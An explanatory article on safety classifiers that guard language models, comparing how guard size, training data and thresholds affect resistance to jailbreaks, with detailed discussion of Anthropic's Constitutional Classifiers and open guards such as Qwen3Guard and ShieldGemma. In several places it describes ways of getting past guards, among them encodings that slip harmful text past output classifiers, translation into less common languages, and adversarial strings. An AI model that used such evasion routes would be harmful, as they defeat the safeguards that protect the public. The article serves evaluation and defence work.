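# Guard model size and resistance to adversarial prompts

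## What a guard model is and how its robustness is measured

A guard model, or guard, is a classifier that labels users' messages to a language model, the model's answers, or both as safe or harmful. The surrounding software blocks text labeled harmful. The model that writes the answers is called the guarded model. Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma are two well-known guards. Like most guards, they are themselves language models retrained for this task.

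Developers add guards because a model's own training to refuse harmful requests often fails. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards, and a universal jailbreak is a strategy that does so for most harmful questions in a domain, such as chemical weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a study from the AI company Anthropic, tested a model against thousands of jailbreak attempts. Refusal training alone blocked 14% of them, and adding guards on both the model's input and its output raised the share blocked to about 95%.

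Guard models vary widely in size. The smallest Qwen3Guard has 0.6 billion parameters, and OpenAI's largest gpt-oss-safeguard has about 120 billion. A larger guard costs more to run on every message, so developers need to know whether it resists adversarial prompts better than a small one, and whether spending the same money on a larger model for the guard to protect would improve safety more. Both answers depend on how testers measure robustness, and the usual scores are easy to misread.

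### The path of one message

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a dangerous chemical procedure and presents the request as a scene from a novel. An input classifier, a guard that reads only the prompt, checks the request first. Blocking the request at this point also saves the cost of running the main model, according to *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, a comparison that the testing firm Artificial Analysis ran in partnership with the chipmaker NVIDIA. In the streaming design of the Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), the prompt instead goes to the guard and the main model at the same time, and the surrounding software interrupts the conversation if the guard flags the prompt.

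If the prompt passes, the guarded model begins to respond, though its refusal training may lead it to decline. An output classifier then checks the answer. It can score the complete text, which makes the user wait, or score each token (a word or a fragment of one) as it appears and halt the stream when a score passes a set limit. By then, the user has already seen the earlier text. When Sharma's team cut the answers at the point where the classifier would have stopped them, they judged that the stop came too late in 1.17% of jailbreak attempts. In an earlier trial, one participant's apparent universal jailbreak turned out to result from a programming error that let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged the answer.

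A guard that reads only the prompt or only the answer can miss some attacks. For example, if the prompt sets up a code for the guarded model to answer in, an output classifier may be unable to make sense of the answer. Sharma and colleagues therefore trained their input classifier to block prompts that try to set up such a code. An exchange classifier addresses the problem more directly by reading the answer together with its prompt, and ShieldGemma checks answers in this way. Other detectors work while the guarded model is processing the text, and *SoK* (2025), a survey of jailbreak guardrails, puts them in their own category. One example is a linear probe, a small linear classifier that reads the guarded model's internal activations. It needs much less computation than a guard model because the guarded model has already done most of it.

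The attack success rate is the share of attempts that obtain the harmful answer. It measures the guard and the model behind it together, so a guard can look better simply because the model refuses more. On a sample of prompts from people who had tried to break Anthropic's system, attacks succeeded about 16% of the time against a version of the model without refusal training and about 14% against the ordinary version. An input classifier reduced the rate to 2%, and adding an output classifier reduced it to 0.5%.

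### From language model to guard

A language model computes how likely each possible next token is, given the text so far. One way to make a guard is to ask such a model a question and train it to answer with a label. Google's ShieldGemma Team (2024), in *ShieldGemma*, placed each message in a template that states a rule, for instance against hate speech, and asks whether the message breaks it. The guard must begin its answer with "Yes" or "No". The team then turned the two probabilities into a score:

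score = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No))

If the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.6 and "No" a probability of 0.2, the score is 0.75. (The full formula also has a temperature and a smoothing term, which the team left at neutral values in its tests.) A score is more useful than a label alone because the operator can decide how high it must be before the guard blocks.

The other way is to attach a classification head, a small extra layer that converts the network's internal representation of the text into a score without generating any words. Anthropic's output classifier has a head that estimates, after each token, whether the complete answer will turn out to be harmful. Early in training, the developers fit each token's score to the label of the whole answer. They then gradually shift towards fitting the highest score so far, which matches how the classifier works in use, where a single high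 score permanently stops the stream.

The Qwen Team built both designs at 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters. To check an answer as it is being written, the label-generating version has to reprocess the entire text each time more is added (every 32 tokens in the team's test), so its running time rises steeply with length. The version with a head processes each token once, so its running time rises almost in proportion to length, but it scores about two points lower on F1, a combined score explained below.

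A guard model's size is its number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. A dense network uses all its parameters on every token, so the computation per token is roughly proportional to the parameter count. An 8-billion-parameter guard needs about thirteen times as much computation as a 0.6-billion-parameter one to process the same text. Delay also grows with size, but less predictably, because it depends on the hardware and on whether the check can run alongside the main model.

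The compute a guard needs also depends on how much text it reads. In a sample of traffic from Anthropic's chatbot, Sharma and colleagues counted an average of about 19,300 input tokens and 600 output tokens. An input classifier would do about 97% of the reading, so enlarging it would add far more compute than enlarging the output classifier. Guards of any size need more compute if they reason in writing before giving a verdict. The reasoning guards in the same study wrote 230 to 250 tokens per check. The pair of guards that the team proposed for practical use added an estimated 23.7% to the compute needed to run the guarded model.

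### Thresholds and error rates

A guard blocks text that scores above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless text, so a guard's error rates depend on the threshold its operator chooses.

The true-positive rate, also called recall, is the share of harmful items that the guard flags. Some papers, such as *TRACE* (2026), a safety benchmark for reasoning models, instead report the false-negative rate, which is 100% minus the true-positive rate. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that the guard flags. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful, and it depends on how common harmful items are in the traffic as well as on the guard. When attacks are rare enough, even a low false-positive rate produces more false alarms than true ones.

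F1 combines precision and recall into one number, their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A guard's F1 score is high only if its precision and recall are both high. Since F1 describes a guard at a single threshold, many developers also report the area under the precision-recall curve. A tester plots precision against recall at each threshold across the whole range and measures the area below the curve. A perfect guard scores 1. The area reflects how well the guard ranks harmful items above harmless ones, including at thresholds that no operator would use.

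These measures can be misleading, as an invented example shows. A small guard catches 80% of attacks at a false-positive rate of 5%, and a large one catches 75% at a false-positive rate of 1%. On catch rates alone, the small guard looks more robust. But raising its threshold until it also flags only 1% of harmless messages lowers its catch rate to 60%. The table shows the results of all three settings on 10,000 messages, 100 of them attacks. The last column gives F1 for a test set that is half attacks and half harmless text.

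| Guard and setting | Attacks caught (of 100) | Harmless messages blocked (of 9,900) | Precision | F1 on this traffic | F1 on a half-and-half test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, 5% false positives | 80 | 495 | 14% | 0.24 | 0.86 |
| Large, 1% false positives | 75 | 99 | 43% | 0.55 | 0.85 |
| Small, 1% false positives | 60 | 99 | 38% | 0.46 | 0.75 |

When false alarms are equal, 40 attacks get past the small guard and 25 get past the large one. The five extra catches in the top row came from the looser threshold, which also blocked 396 more messages. Comparing F1 scores does not prevent this mistake. The small guard has a slightly higher F1 on the half-and-half test, but the large guard has a much higher F1 on the realistic traffic, even though neither guard has changed. Public test sets also differ in their share of unsafe prompts. About 7% of the prompts in ToxicChat, a collection from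 a public chatbot, are toxic, while 44% of those in XSTest, a hand-written set of safe and unsafe prompts, are unsafe.

Guards of different sizes are therefore comparable only at equal false-positive rates, and the result holds only for the rate chosen. The large guard in the example must catch at least 75% at a 5% false-positive rate, because lowering the threshold never releases a message it already blocked. Only a measurement can show whether it would also beat the small guard's 80% at that rate.

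The ranking of two detectors can reverse when the limit on false positives changes. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors that read a guarded model's internal signals, for which the statistics of thresholds are the same as for guards. On Llama-3, with false positives limited to 5%, the detector MTK caught 74.2% of attacks on average and a linear probe caught 68.3%. With a 1% limit, the probe caught 41.6% and MTK only 17.4%. MTK still had the higher AUROC, at 0.962. AUROC is the chance that a random attack scores above a random harmless prompt, and like the area under the precision-recall curve, it covers all thresholds at once.

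To compare guards at a 1% false-positive rate, a tester can run each guard on 1,000 harmless prompts and set its threshold so that ten of them score above it. Using the same threshold for every guard does not work, because a score of 0.5 may correspond to very different false-positive rates in different guards. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) found that Qwen3Guard was among the best guards at separating harmful from harmless text, but that it was wrong with more than 90% confidence considerably more often than the paper's own guard.

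The false-positive rate also depends on the choice of harmless prompts. Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds for 5% false positives on curated instructions and then applied them to prompts from real users, where MTK flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of the harmless ones, depending on the guarded model. A small change in the false-positive rate can make a large difference to the catch rate. For one kind of attack on Llama-2, MTK caught 11.4% of attacks at a false-positive rate of 5.4% and 100% at 7.6%. A test with a few hundred harmless prompts can hardly detect such small changes. XSTest, for example, has 250 safe prompts, so a false-positive rate of 1% means two or three flagged prompts.

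### Disguised requests and attackers who adapt

A guard can be very good at recognizing harmful requests and still be poor at resisting attacks. The same study tested 850 harmful requests with and without a string of text designed to confuse a model. On Llama-2, MTK caught 93.5% of the plain requests but only 11.2% of those with the added string. On Mistral, it caught more than 99% of both. The two cases would have scored nearly the same on a benchmark made up mainly of plain requests. Accuracy on plain harmful requests and robustness to attacks therefore need to be reported separately, and a larger guard's higher accuracy is only weak evidence that it is also more robust.

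Robustness depends on what the attacker is allowed to do. A static test uses a fixed set of attack prompts that were not written to target the guard being tested. It is easy to run, and every guard faces the same prompts. In an adaptive attack, a person or an automated search sees what the particular guard blocks, adjusts the attack and tries again. This is closer to how a determined adversary behaves, and the guard can perform far worse than it does in a static test.

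Some of the evidence for that gap comes from a related problem, prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compares the same defences under fixed attacks and under adaptive attacks, which change after each failure. For the defences that did best against fixed attacks, the attack success rate was low in that test but reached up to 50% under adaptive attacks.

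A failed adaptive attack proves less than a successful one. *RAISED* (2026), another study of prompt injection, tried an automated attack on its defended models. For most of them, the attack never received a reward, so the search had nothing to improve on, and the paper does not count this as robustness. Likewise, a larger guard that survives one automated search may still be vulnerable to a better one.

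Anthropic has run both kinds of test. In the adaptive test, the company invited 405 people to break a guarded model, told them how the system was built and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying, and none of them submitted a report in which the model answered all ten target questions with even half the detail that an unrestricted model would give. However, the guards were set so strictly that the system refused about 44% of ordinary chatbot traffic. A later version raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points, but Sharma and colleagues evaluated it mainly on a static set of attacks. They also replayed prompts from the human trial against improved guards, but cautioned that the participants had never targeted those guards.

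When a tester replays attacks developed against a small guard model on a large one, the test of the large model is static. This gives the large model an unfair advantage, because the prompts were selected for succeeding against the small one. A fair adaptive comparison develops new attacks against each model, with the same effort and the same access.

### What else changes along with size

Few experiments vary only the guard model's size. Other factors usually change with it, and any of them can produce a difference that looks like an effect of size.

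- The base model from which the developer made the guard. Llama Guard went from 8 billion parameters in version 3 to 12 billion in version 4, and a difference between the two may come from the newer release as easily as from the extra parameters.
- The training data. The ShieldGemma Team started from 10,500 training examples and the Qwen Team from more than 1.19 million. Composition counts as well as quantity: when the Qwen Team doubled the proportion of safe examples, the guard became more permissive and relabelled some borderline cases as safe.
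- The threshold, including thresholds that developers build in. Qwen3Guard has a "controversial" label between safe and unsafe, which its strict mode treats as unsafe and its loose mode as safe. On a benchmark with a broad notion of harm, Aegis, the 8-billion guard reaches an F1 of 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. On the more permissive OpenAI Moderation set the order reverses, with 68.8 and 81.3. These are swings of more than twelve points without a change in a single parameter.
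- The prompt template. *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* (2026) covers seven general models that classify images and text on instruction alone. For each model the researchers picked the wording whose probabilities best fitted the training labels, and with that wording two of the seven ranked unsafe and safe inputs worse than chance. Artificial Analysis ran each guard with the template its developer recommends, which is sensible for a buyer but means that the wording differs from guard to guard.

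A within-family comparison uses guards from one developer and one release line that differ mainly in size, which removes much of this confounding but not all of it. The ShieldGemma Team reports one learning rate and one batch size for its guards of 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. Those settings may suit the largest guard better than the smallest, in which case part of the measured gap reflects tuning rather than size. The developer would have to tune each size separately to find out how much.

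## Anthropic's experiment with classifiers of five sizes

Anthropic's study of its Constitutional Classifiers compares guards made from five sizes of one model series, a much wider range of sizes than Qwen3Guard or ShieldGemma offers. Sharma and colleagues trained the guards on the same amount of data with the same settings, and found that larger ones caught more jailbreaks under fixed limits on false positives. They also varied the amount of training data and the number of disguises in it, so readers can compare the benefit of increasing either one with the benefit of increasing size.

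### From written rules to training examples

The classifiers are named after a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language for what the guard should block and allow. The constitution used in the size experiment concerns chemical weapons. Its harmful categories cover obtaining, producing and deploying certain internationally controlled chemicals. Its harmless categories include medicines, household products and school chemistry, and also crimes unrelated to chemistry, such as computer hacking. This guard should therefore allow a question about hacking, which other safeguards have to handle.

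The developers used a helpful-only model, a language model not trained to refuse harmful requests, to turn the rules into training data. It wrote requests in every category of the constitution and then harmful and harmless answers to each one. Another language model filtered out refusals.

The developers then used augmentation to create more examples by changing the form of existing ones while keeping their meaning. A transformation might translate a request, paraphrase it, alter the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model) or apply a known jailbreak technique, and the developers also combined transformations. A request for a forbidden synthesis keeps its harmful label in every version, so the guard can learn to ignore the disguise. To limit false alarms, the developers also included harmless prompts and answers from outside contractors in the training set.

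For the prototype in the human trial, the team had a language model invent more attacks and added them to the training data. They left this material out of the later chemical-weapons guards because the supposedly harmless examples from this process were too close to the forbidden categories and blurred the distinction the guard had to learn.

### Training the input and output classifiers

The chemical-weapons guards start from a base model, which has learned to predict text but has had no training as an assistant. Guards that started from a model with refusal training caught fewer attacks under the same limits on false positives. Sharma and colleagues suspect that refusal training teaches the model a notion of harm that differs from the constitution's. Such a model may treat any discussion of explosives as harmful, for instance, while the constitution covers only chemical weapons.

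The input classifier learns by next-token prediction, as its base model did. Like ShieldGemma, it uses a template, but its template ends with an unfinished sentence about the dialog, and the classifier learns to complete that sentence with the right verdict.

The output classifier has to give a score after every token, so it uses a classification head. Suppose an answer consists of the tokens t₁ to t_T, and y is 1 if the whole answer is harmful and 0 if it is not. Training then minimizes this loss:

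L = λ · L_NTP(t₁…t_T) + Σ L_BCE(y, p_k), summed over k = 1 to T

Here p_k is the classifier's estimate of the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, based on only the first k tokens. L_BCE, the binary cross-entropy, grows as p_k moves away from the label. For a harmful answer it equals −ln p_k, which is 0.11 when p_k is 0.9 and 2.30 when p_k is 0.1. For a harmless answer it equals −ln(1 − p_k), so these two values are swapped. Because the sum runs over every position, the loss is lower when the classifier recognizes a harmful answer early.

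L_NTP is the ordinary loss for predicting the next token of the answer, and λ sets its weight. Sharma and colleagues include it as regularization, to discourage the network from fitting the labels too narrowly. The network must still predict text, which encourages it to keep what it learned in its original training.

The estimate p_k itself changes during training. If s_k is the head's score at token k, then

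p_k = (1 − ω) · s_k + ω · (highest score so far)

The weight ω starts at 0 and reaches 1 three-quarters of the way through training. If an answer's first three tokens score 0.1, 0.7 and 0.3, p₃ is 0.3 at the start, 0.5 when ω is one half, and 0.7 once ω reaches 1. The weight rises gradually because training on the highest score from the beginning can be unstable. Only the highest-scoring token would then contribute to each correction.

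In a direct comparison, both the input and output classifiers caught more attacks with next-token prediction than with a head, and the difference was larger for the input classifier. The team kept the head for the output classifier because it simplified scoring during streaming.

### The size experiment

Sharma and colleagues took snapshots of five sizes from the Claude 3 Sonnet series, labeled XS, S, M, L and XL, and trained an input classifier and an output classifier from each. They kept the hyperparameters (training settings such as the learning rate) and the amount of training data fixed, and dropped training examples longer than 100,000 tokens.

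Each guard's result is its true-positive rate under fixed limits on false positives. The paper specifies three such limits for the complete system of an input and an output classifier, and the size experiment presumably used the same or similar ones. The system may flag at most 5% of single messages from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. It may add at most 0.5 percentage points to the rate without guards on WildChat conversations with several turns, and at most 5 points on OR-Bench, a collection of harmless prompts that look harmful. A guard's threshold is the lowest one that meets all the limits.

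The attacks were jailbreak attempts aimed at ten questions about chemical weapons. The team built them by combining published jailbreak techniques, attacks that its own testers had found against earlier prototypes, and text transformations such as ciphers and translation. They removed every attempt that failed to get a harmful answer from a helpful-only model, so that blocking attacks that did not work could not improve a guard's score. A held-out subset of 5,681 attempts uses techniques and transformations that were not used to augment the training data, and some of these attempts are entirely new jailbreaks.

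The true-positive rate rose consistently with classifier size. For input classifiers, the gap between results on the whole set and on the held-out subset also narrowed with size. The narrowing gap is more relevant to adversarial robustness, because an attacker will look for a disguise that the guard has not seen in training. A small guard that has learned to recognize particular disguises can do well on familiar attacks and still fail on new ones.

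Comparing the held-out attempts with the whole set understates the gap between familiar and held-out attacks, because the whole set includes the held-out attempts. Anthropic mentions 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts in its announcement of the study. If that is the whole set, about 57% of it is held out. A guard that caught 90% of the familiar attacks and 70% of the held-out ones would then score 79% overall. Its held-out score would be 9 points below its overall score, but 20 points below its score on familiar attacks.

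Sharma and colleagues published the results as curves on an axis from 30% to 100%, and they describe the trends in the text without giving percentages for individual sizes. The results are therefore better evidence for how the five guards rank than for how many percentage points separate one size from the next. The caption also mentions no error bars, although several other captions in the paper do, so a small difference between neighboring sizes could be partly due to chance.

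### How large the five models are

Anthropic has not published the parameter counts. A follow-up with the same models does give their relative costs. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, list approximate compute as a share of what XL needs:

| Guard | Compute, as a share of XL | Increase over the next smaller guard |
|---|---|---|
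| XS | 0.6% | |
| S | 2% | 3.3 times |
| M | 9% | 4.5 times |
| L | 25% | 2.8 times |
| XL | 100% | 4 times |

Compute grows about 167-fold from XS to XL. In both Qwen3Guard and ShieldGemma, the largest model has about 13 times as many parameters as the smallest. If compute is roughly proportional to parameters in the Claude models too, Anthropic's comparison covers a range more than ten times as wide. A real trend across that whole range could still be hard to see between neighboring sizes of an open guard model.

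If XL is the model being protected, an input classifier of the same size roughly doubles the compute for reading prompts, while L adds a quarter and M adds 9%. A developer choosing among these three would need to know how much the true-positive rate rises at the upper end of the curve, where each additional point requires the most compute.

Cunningham and colleagues explain that each model's original training used an amount of data proportional to its size, so the experiment measures the combined effect of a larger model and longer original training. They warn that their results may underestimate what a small guard can do, because longer training could have improved the small models. The fixed hyperparameters also raise the same doubt about tuning as in ShieldGemma's case.

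Another result from the follow-up helps explain why a larger guard might handle new disguises better. Cunningham's team trained input classifiers to recognize requests about biological weapons, including a version of XL in which they retrained only the last layer. On a test that included unfamiliar transformations and prompts from human attackers, this version did about as well as a fully retrained L. But its loss on validation data was clearly higher than that of fully retrained guards with the same test performance. Cunningham and colleagues infer that the larger underlying model improved generalization in a way that validation loss did not reflect.

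If they are right, much of the benefit of size comes from what the base model has already learned about language and the subject, and the number of parameters the developer adjusts to make the guard matters less. The narrowing gap among Anthropic's input classifiers fits this explanation, though neither experiment tests it directly.

### Why output classifiers did better on the held-out attacks

The output classifiers caught a larger share of the held-out attacks than of the whole set, which is surprising because new attacks should be harder to catch.

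Sharma and colleagues offer two reasons. The held-out transformations change the prompt, and an output classifier does not receive the prompt. If an unfamiliar transformation gets the guarded model to write out a chemical procedure in plain English, the output classifier receives much the same text as it would after a familiar one, so the text may still resemble its training data.

The other reason, a hypothesis from preliminary experiments, is that some of the held-out jailbreaks seem to make it harder for the guarded model to write a sensible answer. The garbled answers may look more suspicious than fluent ones and so be easier to catch.

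So the held-out subset is a poor test of how well output classifiers handle new attacks. Their true-positive rate rose with size, but only the input classifiers provide evidence that larger guards generalize better. A harder test for output classifiers would need answers in forms absent from the training data.

### Fewer false alarms at the same catch rate

A developer can also use a better guard to reduce false alarms while catching the same number of attacks. Sharma and colleagues measured this on the chemistry questions from two academic tests, MMLU and the much harder, graduate-level GPQA. They set each guard's threshold so that it caught 20% of attacks, then counted how many of these harmless questions it flagged. Larger guards generally flagged fewer.

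The team's guards based on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a cheaper model than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, flagged 1.5% of the MMLU chemistry questions at their normal thresholds but 26% of the expert-level ones from GPQA. Telling a legitimate advanced question from a dangerous one takes knowledge of chemistry, and a larger model probably has more of it. No operator would accept a guard that catches only 20% of attacks, and the experiment doesn't show whether the differences between the sizes would be larger or smaller at a looser threshold.

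### Size compared with training data

The same study includes two experiments that keep the guard's size fixed. In one, the team trained Claude 3.5 Haiku guards on fractions of the training set. In the other, they varied the number of transformations in the augmentation and always used a quarter of the training tokens.

| What the team varied | Range | Reported effect on the true-positive rate | Added compute per message |
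|---|---|---|---|
| Guard size | XS to XL, about 167-fold in compute | Consistent rise | Grows with size |
| Amount of training data | About 1/64 of the set to all of it | Substantial rise | None |
| Number of transformations | 1 to 66 for input classifiers, 0 to 11 for output classifiers | General rise | None |

The curves do not show which of the three changes helped most. Multiplying compute by 167 is not equivalent to multiplying data by 64, and the experiments on size and data used different models. Each result also depends on what the team held constant. For example, extra transformations might have helped less with the full training set, because that set would already have contained more variety.

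In the same study, the developers improved robustness by over 40% without changing the model, by adding training examples generated from the harmless half of the constitution. A guard trained without examples of harmless chemistry labeled as harmless gives such text high scores, so the operator must set a high threshold to stay within the limits on false positives. Many attacks score below that threshold. The added examples lower the scores for harmless chemistry, so the operator can lower the threshold and block those attacks.

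Anthropic's own choice of model supports the same conclusion. The guards in the human trial came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The team later used an improved method to train replacements from Claude 3.5 Haiku, which is cheaper to run and presumably smaller. Sharma and colleagues report that, on the same subject area, the replacements were as robust as the originals and the system's false-positive rate on ordinary traffic was about 1.7%, far below the original system's refusal rate. Too much changed at once to isolate the effect of the smaller model, but better training made up for any robustness it lost, at least on replayed attacks.

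A developer pays for training data once, when making the guard, but pays for a larger guard on every message. For a service with heavy traffic, it therefore makes sense to improve the data first and enlarge the guard only when more data improves it little. Anthropic's experiments do not show when that happens, because the team did not vary size and data together.

### A fixed test of a narrow subject

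Anthropic tested its own guards, and outsiders cannot repeat the experiment without the models and the training data. The guards also had to recognize only requests about chemical weapons and ignore every other kind of harm, whereas a general guard such as ShieldGemma has to cover several kinds. A larger model might have a greater advantage on the broader task because there is more to learn, or a smaller advantage if the examples are mostly obvious. The attack set is narrower still, with 5,681 held-out attempts based on only ten questions, each disguised in hundreds of ways.

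The more serious limitation is that the attacks were static. Sharma and colleagues did not repeat the human trial at each size, which would have taken roughly five times the effort.

A later public demonstration showed that a static test can miss jailbreaks that human attackers find. In the static evaluation of the Haiku-based guards, no single transformation had obtained answers to all ten questions, which the team took as a sign of protection against universal jailbreaks. In February 2025, Sharma and colleagues invited the public to attack a guarded model with eight questions about chemical weapons. Over a week, 339 participants spent roughly 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got past all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants then did, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

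Some conditions favored the attackers. They learned from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to find out by trying to follow the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week. The successful strategies included encodings that got harmful text past the output classifier, a weakness that Anthropic's 2026 successor system addresses with exchange classifiers. The demonstration tested only one system, so it provides no evidence about whether larger guards would have resisted attacks longer.

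## ShieldGemma, Qwen3Guard and YuFeng-XGuard: what the developers report by size

Anthropic published the results for its five sizes as curves, without percentages. The developers of several open guards, whose weights anyone can download, give exact scores for each size. In most of their tests, the largest guard scores higher than the smallest, usually by less than four points. But most of the test prompts are undisguised harmful requests. On the few sets that consist of attacks, a larger Qwen3Guard does better in its strict mode and worse in its loose mode.

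### ShieldGemma

Google released ShieldGemma in July 2024 in versions with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters (2B, 9B and 27B). Each was built from the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 model of the same size. The ShieldGemma Team had language models write about 120,000 examples in English and added 14,000 from a public dataset of conversations. The team then chose 15,000 for human labeling, mostly ones that an older Gemma model could not classify with confidence. Three people labeled each example, and the team used the majority label. It trained the guards on 10,500 of these examples and kept 4,500 for testing.

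ShieldGemma's own test set comes from the same pool as its training data, so two outside benchmarks, OpenAI Moderation and ToxicChat, are a better check of how well the guards generalize. On these, the area under the precision-recall curve averages 0.833 for the 2B guard, 0.845 for the 9B and 0.849 for the 27B. The ShieldGemma paper reports the gains over the 2B guard, which it writes as 1.2% and 1.7%, in percentage points rather than as relative increases.

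Which guard scores best depends on the benchmark. Compared with the 2B guard, the 9B scored 2.0 points higher on OpenAI Moderation and only 0.4 higher on ToxicChat, while the 27B scored 0.1 lower on OpenAI Moderation and 3.3 higher on ToxicChat. On the team's own prompts, the 27B had the lowest score of the three. Because the results on OpenAI Moderation and ToxicChat differ so much, their average is weak evidence of a trend with size.

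These scores also provide little evidence about jailbreaks. OpenAI Moderation consists of text from web pages, and ToxicChat of real questions to a chatbot, which the team scored for toxicity. The team calls the harmful examples in its own test set "adversarial", by which it means that they are likely to draw out harmful content. One of the generated prompts, for instance, is a possibly offensive but undisguised request for a report on how hot-headed and bossy head chefs are.

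The Qwen Team later tested the two larger ShieldGemma guards on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests that researchers use as raw material for jailbreaks. The 9B guard had an F1 of 60.6 and the 27B an F1 of 57.3. Every prompt in this set is harmful, so precision is always 100% and F1 depends only on the catch rate:

catch rate = F1 / (2 − F1)

The scores therefore correspond to catch rates of about 43% and 40%. ShieldGemma's narrow scope probably explains part of this poor result. Its rules cover six kinds of harm, such as hate speech and dangerous content. HarmBench also includes requests to violate copyright, which those rules do not forbid, so adding parameters would not help the guard catch them.

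### Qwen3Guard

Qwen3Guard, released in 2025, comes in sizes of 0.6B, 4B and 8B, all built from instruction-tuned Qwen3 models. Nearly half of the training data is in Chinese or English, and the Qwen Team used machine translation to extend the data to 15 more languages. The version that generates labels outputs a severity (safe, controversial or unsafe) and a category of harm. For answers, it also outputs whether the main model refused. The published scores use these labels directly, so they allow sizes to be compared at only two thresholds, strict mode, which counts controversial text as unsafe, and loose mode, which counts it as safe.

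The team had few examples that people had labeled controversial, so it created more from disagreements between models. It split the training data in half and, on each half, trained models with different proportions of safe and unsafe examples, so that some leaned toward "safe" and others toward "unsafe". These models then labeled the other half, and the team marked any example they disagreed on as controversial. A final round of training with a larger Qwen3 model as teacher corrected some labeling errors. "Controversial" therefore means roughly that the verdict changes with the mix of training examples. All three sizes learn the label from the same data, but each may apply it to a different share of new text.

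On seven sets of English prompts, Qwen3Guard's average F1 rises from 88.1 at 0.6B to 89.3 at 4B and 90.0 at 8B. On English answers, the averages are 82.0, 83.7 and 83.9. Most of the improvement comes between 0.6B and 4B, an almost sevenfold increase in parameters. Doubling the size to 8B adds 0.7 points on prompts and 0.2 on answers.

Size helps much more in languages with little training data. On prompts from RTP-LX, a collection of toxic text in dozens of languages, the average score rises from 74.8 to 81.6 and then to 85.0 as the model grows. In strict mode, the gain from 0.6B to 8B is 1.9 points in English but 11.7 points across the 30 languages that the Qwen Team groups as "others". This could matter for robustness because attackers sometimes translate a request into a less common language to get it past a guard. But the RTP-LX prompts are toxic rather than adversarial, so the scores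 don't show how much of the gain would carry over to translated attacks.

For its averages, the Qwen Team also counted whichever mode scored higher on each benchmark, but an operator has to pick a mode without knowing how each message should be labeled. With one mode throughout, the English prompt averages, from the smallest guard to the largest, are 84.7, 85.6 and 86.2 in strict mode and 84.6, 86.2 and 86.3 in loose mode. Every guard scores about three or four points lower this way, and the gain from the smallest to the largest shrinks slightly, from 1.9 points to about 1.6.

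One of the seven sets, WildGuardTest, mixes plain and disguised prompts. The strict-mode scores on it are 87.7, 85.6 and 88.9, so the 4B guard appears to do worst. The 85.6 is probably a mistake, because another table in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives the finished 4B guard 88.4. If 88.4 is right, the 4B guard averages 89.7 over all seven sets, and doubling its size adds only 0.3 points.

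### YuFeng-XGuard

Another group at Alibaba, the company behind Qwen, built YuFeng-XGuard. In *YuFeng-XGuard*, Lin, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe an 8B and a 0.6B version, both with the Qwen3 architecture. They collected 2.8 million training examples, and large language models wrote and checked the labels. The guard's first token is either "safe" or one of 28 kinds of risk, and the probability of that token serves as its score. The guard can then explain its verdict, but an operator who needs a faster answer can stop it after the first token.

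The developers trained the two sizes differently. The 8B guard learned from the labeled examples. The 0.6B guard learned by distillation, which trains a small "student" model to reproduce the output probabilities of a larger "teacher", here the 8B guard. If p is the teacher's probability for each possible token and q the student's, the training combines two measures of the difference between them:

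forward divergence = Σ p · ln(p / q)

reverse divergence = Σ q · ln(q / p)

The forward divergence is large when a token is likely under the teacher but unlikely under the student, and the reverse divergence is large in the opposite case. The teacher's probabilities give the student more information than labels do. If the teacher gives "safe" a probability of 0.45 and "hacker attack" 0.55, a label records only "hacker attack", while the probabilities also show that the case was close.

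Distillation usually helps a small model, so the gap between the two sizes is probably smaller than if both had learned from labels alone. Across ten sets of prompts, the 0.6B guard averages 82.5 and the 8B guard 82.8. The gap is again wider in the multilingual tests, at 80.8 against 83.9 on prompts and 80.7 against 83.8 on answers. Most of this gap comes from RTP-LX, where the averages are 76.6 and 82.1 on prompts and 83.6 and 88.4 on answers. Lin and colleagues used the same threshold for both sizes, so the false-positive rates may differ.

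### Granite Guardian and HaloGuard

IBM's Granite Guardian has a 2B and an 8B version. *Granite Guardian* (2024) reports that instruction-tuned models made better guards than base models, the opposite of Anthropic's result. The training data also included jailbreaks, some from automated attacks on language models and others from a language model that used 24 strategies to disguise plain harmful requests.

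The developers combined several public test sets of prompts and answers and used a threshold of 0.5 for both guards. The 2B guard had an F1 of 67.4 and the 8B guard 75.8, the largest gain in English among these families. But the small guard caught slightly more of the harmful items, 74.7% against 73.5%. Its lower F1 comes entirely from false alarms. Recall and F1 together imply a precision of about 61% for the 2B guard and 78% for the 8B. With about 40% of the test items harmful, the false-positive rates follow from

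false-positive rate = recall × (1 − precision) / precision × (harmful items / harmless items)

and come to roughly 31% and 14%. A comparison of catch rates alone would thus favor a guard that flags more than twice as many harmless items. The AUROC is 0.782 for the 2B guard and 0.871 for the 8B, so at equal false-positive rates the larger guard would probably catch more.

*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a newer family that allows a fairer comparison between sizes. The company Astroware AI trained a 0.8B and a 4B input classifier from Qwen3.5 models, using the same 1,227,290 examples, three passes and the same batch size for both. Training on two GPUs took 8 hours for the 0.8B guard and 31 hours for the 4B guard. The examples include pairs in which a harmless prompt shares the topic and vocabulary of a harmful one but has a different purpose. These pairs teach the guard to judge what the user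 wants instead of reacting to alarming words.

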